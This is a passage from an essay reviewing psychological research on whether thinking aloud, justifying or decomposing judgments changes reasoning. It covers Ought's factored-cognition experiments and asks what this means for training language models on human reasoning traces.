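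The harm from talking depended on whether a problem was spatial, not on whether it required insight. Talking lowered success on spatial problems from 49% to 42% for those that required insight and from 41% to 35% for those that didn't. On verbal problems, success stayed about the same for insight problems (65% and 64%) and rose from 54% to 61% for the others. Gilhooly and colleagues count 14 of the 16 spatial problems as harder for the talkers. The solution rates they list support only 12, but that is still far more than the 3 of 16 verbal problems.

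Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) found in *When distraction helps* that the effect of thinking aloud can depend on when performance is measured. They gave 96 people three spatial insight problems, with seven and a half minutes for each. By the end, people who thought aloud had solved 56% and silent people 53%, but halfway through, the think-aloud group was well behind. The evidence for that early gap is weaker than it looks, because they tested it after noticing it in a graph and treated each person's three attempts as if they came from different people.

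Some participants counted from one to seven aloud, over and over, while they worked, and others listened to a recording of the same numbers. Both groups did better than the people who worked in silence. If this result holds up, moving one's mouth doesn't by itself make people do worse. People who work in silence presumably talk to themselves too, and the counting may have helped by interfering with inner speech.

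*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reports the largest effect since 1993. Sixty students saw a drawing of a deer made of five lines and had to make it look in another direction by moving one line. Another 60 got a sum in which they had to replace letters with numbers. Half of each group talked while they worked, and the other half stayed silent. On the deer problem, 13% of the talkers succeeded, compared with 57% of the silent students. The talkers did better on the sum, which 80% of them solved, compared with 30% of the silent students.

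| Experiment | Insight problems | Time limit | Effect of talking on the share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooler and colleagues, fourth experiment, no hint | 3, at least 2 of them spatial | 6 minutes | 35 points lower |
| Fleck and Weisberg | 3 | 10 minutes | No reliable difference |
| Gilhooly and colleagues | 16, half of them spatial | 4 minutes | 1 point lower on verbal problems, 7 points lower on spatial ones |
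| Ball and colleagues | 3, all spatial | 7.5 minutes | Lower halfway through, 3 points higher at the end |
| Macchi and colleagues | 1, spatial | 10 minutes | 44 points lower |

Ball and colleagues suggest that time limits explain much of the conflict, because talkers may catch up given enough time. That would fit the difference between the 1993 experiments and Fleck and Weisberg's, but not the whole table. Gilhooly and colleagues gave people the least time and found little harm, while Macchi and colleagues allowed ten minutes and found the most harm.

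The spatial explanation is more convincing, and it also applies to Macchi's experiment, where the insight problem was a picture and the other problem used letters and numbers. *Skimming the Surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004) describes further support from a study of Raven's matrices by DeShon and colleagues. Talking hurt people's performance on the items that call for a visual strategy, but not on those they could reason through verbally. This could explain why Russo and colleagues saw no overall change on the same test.

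Still, a spatial effect of 6 or 7 points is too small to explain gaps of 35 and 44. Schooler and colleagues anticipated the spatial explanation and noted that talking had hurt students about equally on the insight problems without a visual element, though three problems are too few to settle this. They also chose those three because the effect had been strongest on them in the first two experiments, which is a sensible way to look for a mechanism but probably overstates the harm for insight problems in general.

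Differences in the instructions may explain some of the rest. Schooler and colleagues told students to voice "anything you read, questions you ask yourself and so forth". Gilhooly and colleagues report that Ericsson and Simon objected to this departure from the standard wording. It may have prompted students to reread the problem and so strengthened their first, misleading interpretation of it. Macchi and colleagues asked people to explain the procedure they were using, which is Level 3 in Ericsson and Simon's scheme and should change how people think. The jump from 30% to 80% on the sum fits the wider finding that explaining tends to improve performance. But there was only one problem of each type, so something peculiar to the deer problem could have produced much of the gap.

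Few people have directly compared instructions to think aloud with instructions to explain. Nkenguruke (2026) did so with 28 people in *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, a student thesis at Lund University. Neither instruction reliably changed how many problems they solved, but talking slowed them down on spatial ones. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the number solved.

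Some of the disagreement may also come from reading too much into null results. Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier experiments using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

B = p(data | talking hurts) / p(data | talking makes no difference)

A B well above 1 is evidence of harm, a B well below 1 is evidence of no effect, and a B near 1 means that the data don't clearly favour either. An ordinary significance test can be non-significant in both of the last two cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Kiyokawa and Dienes concluded that some researchers had wrongly reported no verbal overshadowing. This is a good reason not to treat the failed replications as proof that talking is harmless, but it doesn't show that the harm is close to 35 points.

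The experiments suggest that putting thoughts into words probably makes people do somewhat worse on spatial problems. A large negative effect specific to insight problems is much more doubtful, and may appear only with certain problems and instructions.

### Finding the wrong analogy

Talking can also change what people remember. Lane and Schooler had 32 students read 16 short stories and later gave them eight new ones. The students had to say whether each new story was analogous to one they had already read, meaning that it had the same moral or pattern of events. Half the students thought aloud as they decided.

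One set of stories shows how the test works. In the first, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the second, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who makes the same promise, then shoots her with a bolt fitted with those feathers. In the third, a small country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. The eagle story looks more like the hawk story, but the computer story has the same plot as the hawk story.

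For each new story, the students had already read one lookalike and one true analogy. Students who worked silently named an average of 1.1 lookalikes and 1.8 true analogies, compared with 4.4 and 0.9 for those who thought aloud. The difference in true analogies was not statistically reliable. Those who thought aloud also named more stories overall (5.3 against 2.9), so they may simply have been less choosy about what counted as an analogy.

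Lane and Schooler repeated the experiment with another 32 students. To make them more careful, they asked everyone to indicate whether they had a specific reason for each choice, without saying what it was. The two groups no longer differed reliably in how many stories they named, but the talkers still named reliably more lookalikes and reliably fewer true analogies. The groups were small, and in both experiments they differed in vocabulary, which Lane and Schooler corrected for statistically. The result is plausible but could use a larger replication.

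If this explanation is right, talking can change the reasoning itself, which is a different problem from a transcript that leaves out a step. Someone who says "hunter, feathers, bird" aloud may then remember another story about a hunter, feathers and a bird. Her transcript could accurately record a search that talking had pushed in the wrong direction.

### How could words do harm?

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) groups the proposed explanations into three types. The content of a description may interfere with the original memory, the act of describing may shift people into a different way of processing what they see, or describing may make them more reluctant to choose anyone from a line-up.

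The best evidence that putting thoughts into words can make people do worse comes from people who perceive more than they can describe. In a study by Melcher and Schooler, people tasted a wine, either described it or did something else, and then tried to pick it out from others. Describing the wine made regular drinkers with no training worse at recognising it. It didn't harm the performance of trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or of people who didn't drink wine, who presumably had noticed little that they couldn't describe. These groups could have differed in other ways, so Melcher and Schooler later trained people to recognise mushrooms. Describing the mushrooms made people worse at recognising them if the training had only taught them to tell mushrooms apart by eye, but better if it had taught them concepts for the mushrooms.

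Pressure to say more seems to increase the harm. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) varied how freely people guessed when they described a face. According to Chin and Schooler, the harm was strongest when people had to fill 25 lines even if they were guessing, which fits the idea that they invented details and then confused them with what they had seen. Chin and Schooler add that struggling to fill the lines might also make people doubt their memory and become more cautious.

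However, interference can't be the full explanation. If a bad description damages memory, people who write better descriptions should recognise the face more often, and many studies have found no such link. Describing one thing can also make people worse at recognising things they didn't describe. Brown and Lloyd-Jones showed people 13 faces and had them describe only the last one, which made them worse at recognising the other 12 as well. Another study found that describing a car made people worse at recognising a face.

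A shift in processing explains these results more easily. People seem to recognise a face largely from how its parts fit together, but when they describe it they go through the parts one by one, and this habit may carry over to the next face they look at. Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift*, cites evidence that tasks which make people concentrate on separate features do about as much harm as describing, and that a non-verbal task afterwards can undo the harm. A temporary shift would also explain why 20 minutes of crossword made such a difference in the replication, although the two gaps were confounded, so other explanations are possible. It is harder to explain why a general shift would not impair wine experts.

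The third explanation is that describing a face makes people more cautious about choosing anyone. It is based on the kinds of mistakes people make. Among people in the replication who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were less likely to accuse someone else and more likely to say he wasn't there. The robber was in every line-up, so "not present" was always wrong. Suppose two groups of 100 witnesses remember his face equally well, and 70 in each group think his photograph is the best match. In the group that didn't describe him, 15 of the 70 feel too unsure to choose, so 55 identify him. In the group that did, 25 feel too unsure, so 45 identify him. Correct identifications are 10 percentage points lower in the second group, even though its memory of the face is no worse.

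Alogna and colleagues suggest testing the caution explanation with line-ups that don't include the robber, where extra caution would lead to more correct answers. But caution doesn't explain the other findings. Lane and Schooler's first group of talkers became less choosy, and the triangle of coins puzzle has no "not present" option.

*When do words hurt?*, a review of how verbalization affects visual memory, argues that the harm may come from several processes and notes that the demands of the final test can weaken or even reverse it.

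### Which traces are most misleading?

A trace is least likely to misrepresent good silent thinking when each step produces something a person can say and needs for the next step, as in a logic puzzle or a short derivation. Talking rarely hurts performance much on these problems, except in mental addition, because of the load on memory. More often, the trace is distorted because people who explain themselves work more carefully than they would in silence, as the students who replaced letters with numbers may have done.

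Thinking aloud is riskier on spatial problems. It seems to lower success only slightly on average, but the speaker has to turn a picture into words, and a reader can't tell how much of the picture was lost. In the Game of 24, going through the factor pairs of 24 is easy to say aloud, while noticing that two eights cancel is closer to seeing a pattern. Transcripts may therefore overrepresent listing factor pairs relative to noticing patterns, though nobody has tested this.

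The most misleading traces probably come from tasks that depend on recognising something as a whole, such as a face, a taste or the plot that two otherwise different stories share. The speaker's training also matters. A trained wine taster may describe what she noticed fairly accurately, but an enthusiastic amateur may leave out most of what he based his judgement on, and describing the wine may make him worse at recognising it.

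Insight problems could belong in either group, depending on which experiments are right. If the deer result is typical, collecting transcripts would also select for an unusual set of solvers. About 17 of Macchi's 30 silent students solved the deer problem but left no record of how. Only 4 of the 30 who talked solved it, so a developer who kept only the correct transcripts would be training a model on those four students' reasoning.

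## Does having to justify or break up a judgment change it?

Most people who write out reasoning for a language model have to explain themselves, as Macchi's students did. They write for a reader, often in a fixed format, so the reassuring results on plain thinking aloud may not apply to them.

A fixed format usually makes people give reasons, split the problem into parts, or both. Either can change their answer as well as their steps, sometimes for the better.

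### Giving reasons for a preference

Benjamin Franklin recommended both justifying a judgment and breaking it up. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, he advised the scientist Joseph Priestley to write the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, add to them over three or four days, and see where the balance lay.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that analysing a preference can move it further from expert opinion. In their first study, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed with experts' ratings less than students who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students gave their preferences for college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. The choices of both groups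 matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons and evaluating many attributes harm judgment in different ways. Looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. A student who likes a jam's flavour may find its lumps easier to comment on, and then mark it down for them. Evaluating many attributes can push every rating towards the middle. Suppose a student would give two courses 8 and 4 at a glance. After going through ten attributes, she has found something good and something bad about each, and gives them 6.5 and 5.5. She still prefers the same course, but a much smaller error would now reverse the order.

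Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing their reasons, so analysis could leave them worse off, though they concede that a preference that changes after analysis may be better informed and less impulsive. They tested this with posters that students could take home. Students who had analysed their reasons chose a different type of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. This is better evidence of harm than students disagreeing with experts about jam, because these students were judging by their own standards.

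McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, asked whether the harm from giving reasons depends on the task. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, which repeats the jam result with different material, but better at estimating facts such as the length of a river. This gives some support to Wilson and Schooler, though their 49 students are too few to show how large the effect on jam ratings is.

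Developers often have people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and may ask for a reason as well. If the jam result also applies here, asking for a reason could change which reply people choose. Someone who liked a reply because it was tactful may find it easier to write that the other reply had more examples, and so choose that one instead. This is a guess, but a developer could easily check it by collecting some of the choices without asking for reasons.

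### Explaining in order to learn

Explaining has a much better record when people are trying to understand something. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had 14 eighth-grade students explain each line of a text about the circulatory system to themselves as they read, while ten others read the text twice. The students who explained improved more between tests taken before and after reading. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 such comparisons in *Inducing Self-Explanation* and found an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student who explained did better than about 71% of those who didn't.

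A likely reason is that texts leave things out. A sentence may mention that a wall divides the two sides of the heart without saying what the wall is for. A student who has to explain the sentence, rather than just read it, may work out that the wall keeps blood from the lungs separate from blood returning from the rest of the body.

The same habit can mislead people when the material is less regular. In two experiments reported in *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), participants learned to categorise artifacts in one and people in the other. Explaining encouraged them to look for a broad pattern, which hindered learning when the pattern had exceptions. Suppose most of the machines made at one factory are red but two are blue. Someone who has to explain why each machine comes from that factory will be tempted to rely on colour, and may keep getting the blue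 ones wrong. They would have no particular reason to make that mistake if they just memorised the machines.

These results are reasonably consistent with each other. Explaining makes people search for a general principle, which helps if a good one exists and hurts if the best available principle is only mostly true. An annotator who explains why a proof works can find a good principle. One who explains why a sentence sounds rude may well find only a mostly true one, and the written explanation will probably mention the principle and leave out the exceptions.

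### When someone else will check the reasoning

Many annotators also know that somebody will review what they write. Psychologists call it process accountability when people expect to justify how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability when they answer only for the result. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested whether process accountability changes how people make judgments.

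In the first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how toxic cartoon bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50. The bugs differed in their legs, antennae, wings and spots, each of which had a value from 0 to 5. The toxicity was

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

The products make the rule hard to learn. Raising x₁ by one point adds 6.4 to the toxicity when x₂ and x₃ are both 5, but only 0.5 when either of them is 0. Someone who gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up will make large errors. Comparing the new bug with remembered bugs from earlier trials works better. The second experiment, with 110 people, used y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, which a weighted sum of the features fits perfectly.

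Everyone made 250 estimates with feedback. After 20 randomly chosen estimates, people in the justification group had to explain their estimate, without giving the number, so that someone else could reproduce it. Their chance of winning a voucher was higher if another person could get close to their estimate from the explanation. In the first experiment, another group broke the same 20 estimates into parts by indicating how much each feature had contributed.

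Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to push people towards adding up features, since that is easier to defend than saying a bug looks like one seen before. This shift should have hurt people's performance in the first experiment and helped it in the second. To find out which method each person used, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of each method to the training estimates and checked which model best predicted the person's estimates for new bugs.

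| Task and group | Best described as adding up features | Average error on new bugs |
|---|---|---|
| With products, justified | 49% | 6.2 |
| With products, split into parts | 36% | 5.7 |
| With products, neither | 44% | 5.5 |
| Additive, justified | 78% | 6.2 |
| Additive, neither | 87% | 5.8 |

Neither prediction came true. In the first experiment, the errors on new bugs were about five and a half times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the second, the evidence was about 11 to 1 against justifying having improved accuracy. The researchers also found strong evidence against a shift in method. This test is more direct than those in most of the think-aloud studies, because the researchers inferred the method from the estimates and did not rely on self-reports.

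Justifying an estimate made people slightly less confident in it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but their confidence recovered on the next trial. Hoffmann and colleagues also rated the justifications and found that people who gave reasons more often, or gave fuller ones, were no more accurate than the rest. A developer who kept only the annotators with the best-written justifications would not have selected better judges of bugs.

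The result is a limited guide to annotation, because annotators may have to explain every item, often before answering. People in the study justified only 8% of their estimates, always after making them, and never while judging the new bugs. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that so few justifications may not have motivated people to change their approach. They also noticed that most people mentioned superficial features instead of reflecting on how they had judged.

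Earlier studies, several of them reviewed by Hoffmann and colleagues, disagree about whether process accountability helps. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found in 2011 that it improved accuracy on additive tasks but not on one that seems to depend on remembering examples. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no gain in accuracy in 1996, although in one experiment people became better at judging how sure to be. Their participants also used irrelevant information more often. In a 2011 study by DeCaro and colleagues, videotaping people while they learned categories made them learn worse when they had to combine several features by feel, but not when a simple rule worked.

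The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. De Langhe's team compared people who had to justify their process with people who had to justify their results, while Hoffmann's team compared people who had to justify their process with people who had to justify nothing. If having to justify results makes people's judgments worse, having to justify the process will look helpful in De Langhe's comparison even if it has no effect. Hoffmann's team favours this explanation, and a few earlier null results support it. But it doesn't explain Ashton's finding in the early 1990s that stating reasons could improve accuracy even without social pressure.

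### Splitting an estimate into parts

People in the bug experiment had little to gain from splitting the judgment, because they could learn the right numbers from feedback. Splitting should help more when someone has to estimate a quantity they have never seen. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked one group such questions directly and asked another group the same questions broken into parts. The second group answered more accurately, especially on questions that people knew little about.

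A question from a later dataset shows how this works. How many cells are there in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog? Few people have any idea, but they can try to estimate the volume of the frog, F, and the volume of one of its cells, C, and then divide. If the estimate of F is too high by a factor f and the estimate of C by a factor c, the final answer is too high by a factor f/c. In logarithms, the error is

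log f − log c

Someone who makes both volumes three times too large gets the right answer, because the errors cancel. Someone who makes the frog three times too large and the cell three times too small is out by a factor of nine. If the two errors are unrelated and average out to zero, their variances add, so splitting helps only when

σ_F² + σ_C² < σ_N²

where σ_F and σ_C are the typical errors in the logarithms of the two volumes, and σ_N is the typical error of a direct guess. For a frog's cells, a direct guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and two rough volumes will probably beat it. For the number of pupils in one's own school, a direct guess may be within 20%. Multiplying a guessed number of classes by a guessed class size could easily be worse.

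In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that splitting a problem into parts improved estimates when the answer was extreme and uncertain. They reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting had improved accuracy on the nine problems of this kind but not on the other six. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Splitting helped on the same kind of problem, but often made estimates worse on the others. A rule that annotators must always break a question down would therefore improve some answers and damage others.

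The frog question comes from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to use AI for open-ended questions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split numerical questions as people do. The researchers found that the model could learn this only from highly structured examples. Each one had a question, a formal restatement, the quantities to estimate, and an instruction for combining them, such as "A1 / A2". Even then, the model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time on questions held back from training. (A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since one could also get the number of cells from the frog's weight.)

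Ought chose the format partly by measuring how quickly models learned from each kind of data. The error of a model on new examples tends to fall as a power of the amount of data:

L = aD^(−b)

Here D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the task. Halving the error takes k = 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times as much if b is 0.5 and 16 times if b is 0.25. Ought estimated k from small samples of different kinds of estimation tasks and used the results to choose its format. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it meant the format reflected both how people estimate and what GPT-2 could learn. For example, someone who would only have compared the frog with a fingernail had to give two volumes and divide one by the other.

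### Passing a problem from person to person

Ought was mainly interested in factored cognition, which splits up whole problems and not only estimates. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains that the aim was to make a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise. Splitting also helps with collecting training data, because it is much easier to record people doing a ten-minute task than a ten-year one.

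In late 2018 Ought tested whether people could solve programming problems by relay (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require code. After ten minutes, the player passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player got the correct answer. In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

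The low success rate doesn't show how much the relay itself hurt performance, because nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. The 48 hours over 40 problems average only 72 minutes each, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes alone. Ought (2018) also pointed out in its first report on the experiment that some players could not have solved the problems at all.

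The accounts of what went wrong are more useful. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the full ten minutes reading it. On the problem with the longest chain, 41 players took turns, and a single faulty line of code remained at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't long enough for that. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require this understanding, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

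Players adapted by crossing out dead ends, labelling their notes so that others could skip parts, and spending some turns only on tidying up. The resulting documents record reasoning written for the next person, so a model trained on them would be trained on a lot of restating and summarising that someone working alone would not need.

Even a good explanation can hurt the performance of the person who receives it. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people took turns improving how they used a tool and could tell the next person only a limited amount. People who received a theory of why the tool worked could do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. This resembles the trouble with exceptions that Williams and colleagues found, except that here the explanation misled someone other than the person who gave it.

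Ought also split reading-comprehension questions into trees of smaller questions. A participant could answer a question or pass smaller ones to other people, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours this way. The organisers came to think that the time limit caused needless panic, and that they should instead limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

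### Judging one step of an argument

By 2019 Ought had mostly switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces, which is often easier, as with a completed Sudoku. In one version, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which became the same kind of task for another judge. The resulting trees of tasks still grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

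Ought (2020) then tried something simpler. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through several smaller claims. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some saw a smaller claim with its quotations and rated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with the smaller claims and rated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller ones were.

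| Argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Quotations directly under the claim | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Quotations under smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected everything would have scored about 51%, so the arguments helped only a little. These figures also overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the best way of combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results. With other reasonable settings, accuracy for the longer arguments fell to 59% or 55%. Ought could not say whether accuracy was really higher for the longer arguments than for the short ones, which is the comparison closest to the effect of splitting, since a judge of a short argument saw all of it.

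The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the scoring rule made this costly. It accepted a claim only if every step passed. If judges pass each sound step with probability v, independently, then a sound argument with n steps passes with probability

vⁿ

The longer arguments had about four steps on average. At that length, a sound argument would pass 66% of the time with v = 0.9 and 41% of the time with v = 0.8. With 20 steps, it would pass only 12% of the time even with v = 0.9. Ought hoped that deeper trees would improve accuracy, but they will do so only if smaller steps are easier to judge and v rises enough to outweigh the effect of the extra steps.

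Judges who saw only quotations from a review missed some of its information. Quotations could run to about 200 characters, while a whole review might have 5,000. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only these could reasonably believe the claim. The review made clear in several places that the characters were older (one had finished college), but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression.

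Judges were also bad at noticing missing steps. In another argument, the smaller claims established that a film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its *political statement* was spreading, but the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the format allowed only quotations and the gap was not in any sentence the expert could quote.

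Checking a reasoning trace can fail in the same way. A reader who checks each line against the one before may approve every line and still miss something the writer never considered. This can't do much harm in the Game of 24, where the numbers and rules fit on one line, but in a film review or medical history, the meaning of one sentence may depend on another a page away.

### Is thinking harder to divide than other work?

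The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in August 2022 that nobody should have expected Ought's relay to work, because people in companies already divide up thinking badly. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law relies on a lawyer who has only a rough idea of what she wants from a contract. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who knew the law would write alone. Factories do divide some work very well, but a plan to make AI safe by splitting every problem would fail if people missed something crucial in even one part they couldn't divide.

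A relay participant had also told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that when a problem was solved, it was usually by one person who ignored them and did all the work in a single turn. But on a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer in three attempts.

Other researchers replied that companies are a poor guide to what AI could do. Employees have goals of their own, whereas copies of one model might share theirs. A company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, but a developer could train a procedure into a model once and use it in every copy. The copies could also vastly outnumber any workforce. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said that researchers should test it on people. But Wentworth thought that even well-meaning people in small start-ups have trouble coordinating, and that organisations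 tend to have more trouble as they grow.

Another reply was that companies do things no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours, and that the relevant test is whether they can succeed when nobody does more than a small part. That seems to be the right test, but the relay can't settle the dispute because inexperienced strangers with ten minutes each are an unusually hard case. One of the researchers who replied had predicted before the relay began that they would struggle with the harder problems. For now, the evidence supports the modest conclusion that splitting a task works when each part makes sense by itself, and that people often can't tell in advance which parts will.

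### Which changes are worth imitating?

A model might as well learn from the better method, even if people use it only when someone makes them, as long as the format improves answers on the kind of problem the model will face.

By that standard, the best case for a fixed format is a numerical estimate whose parts people know better than the whole. Hardly anyone estimates the number of cells in a frog by dividing the frog's volume by a cell's without being prompted, but people who do will usually get closer to the right number, and a model can copy every step. Explaining a text that rests on general principles is probably an improvement too, as are the multiplications that students in Russo and colleagues' study seem to have done more willingly when they had to think aloud while choosing between gambles.

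Asking for reasons is a bad idea when the answer is a matter of taste or depends on many small impressions. If a developer needs both a preference and the reasons for it, it would be safer to collect the preference before mentioning reasons, since the bug experiment suggests that occasionally having to justify a judgment afterward changes it little. But the reasons then come too late to have produced the preference, so a model trained to write them first would be imitating an order that the person didn't follow.

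Developers can also measure the change before paying for a large dataset. They could have some annotators answer in the required format and others answer however they like, then compare the two groups' accuracy on questions with known answers. Preferences have no answer key, but developers could instead ask people some weeks later whether they still like what they chose, as in the poster experiment.

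## Do people report the real causes of their choices?

An explanation given after a choice can't have caused it, but may still describe what did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are badly placed to describe the causes of their judgments because they have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind them. They argued that people often miss what influenced them, and that the explanations people give closely resemble the guesses of outsiders who weren't there. They concluded that both groups rely on shared beliefs about what usually causes what, rather than on observation of the mental process.

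### Missing the cause

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to say "Tide" more often when they had to name a detergent. On average, eight such pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

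When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third of the students said they probably had. To see whether these students had really noticed an influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated

awareness ratio = (students who reported an influence) / (students the pair influenced)

They estimated how many answers the pair had influenced by comparing students who had learned it with students who hadn't. If 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair and 10 out of 100 say it without, the pair probably produced about 10 of the 20 answers. Across the eight words, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of the estimated number influenced. If students could feel the influence, they shouldn't have missed it entirely for some words and over-reported it for others.

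The students' own reasons weren't necessarily false, though. Tide's fame presumably helped bring it to mind, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right that something else affected them more than the influence being studied. A student who mentions only that her mother uses Tide may be giving an incomplete explanation.

That defence doesn't work for their best-known experiment. They asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position. Asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Knit, weave and sheerness are natural reasons to prefer one pair of stockings, but these pairs didn't differ in any of them. (The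 researchers came across the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with smells.)

Nisbett and Wilson found a similar pattern in older work on problem solving. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the moving cord had helped. Some people had first watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found useless as a hint. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had helped. As Nisbett and Wilson point out, this was a single spatial problem, and people may find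 spatial reasoning especially hard to describe.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, but students who didn't read it rated the impact almost exactly the same.

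These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They admit this and add that their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports.

### Where the explanations come from

The second half of the argument depends heavily on an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, was an excellent student, had spilled coffee during her interview, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating.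 A separate group of observers, who read no file, only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

The true effect of a fact is the difference between the average ratings with and without it. Nisbett and Bellows correlated the readers' reports with these effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

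| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where the observers did just as well (0.98). Everybody knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so a reader could answer correctly without observing her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a person's report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

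Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. They thought researchers should study when people have access rather than whether they do.

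Averages could hide accurate reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, by the same amount, and every reader described her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the averages would not show that the readers were right. Each correlation in the table also compares only five facts, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.86 and 0.90. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that readers knew nothing. The close match between readers and observers is harder to dismiss, because it appeared for all four ratings.

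### What can the stockings show?

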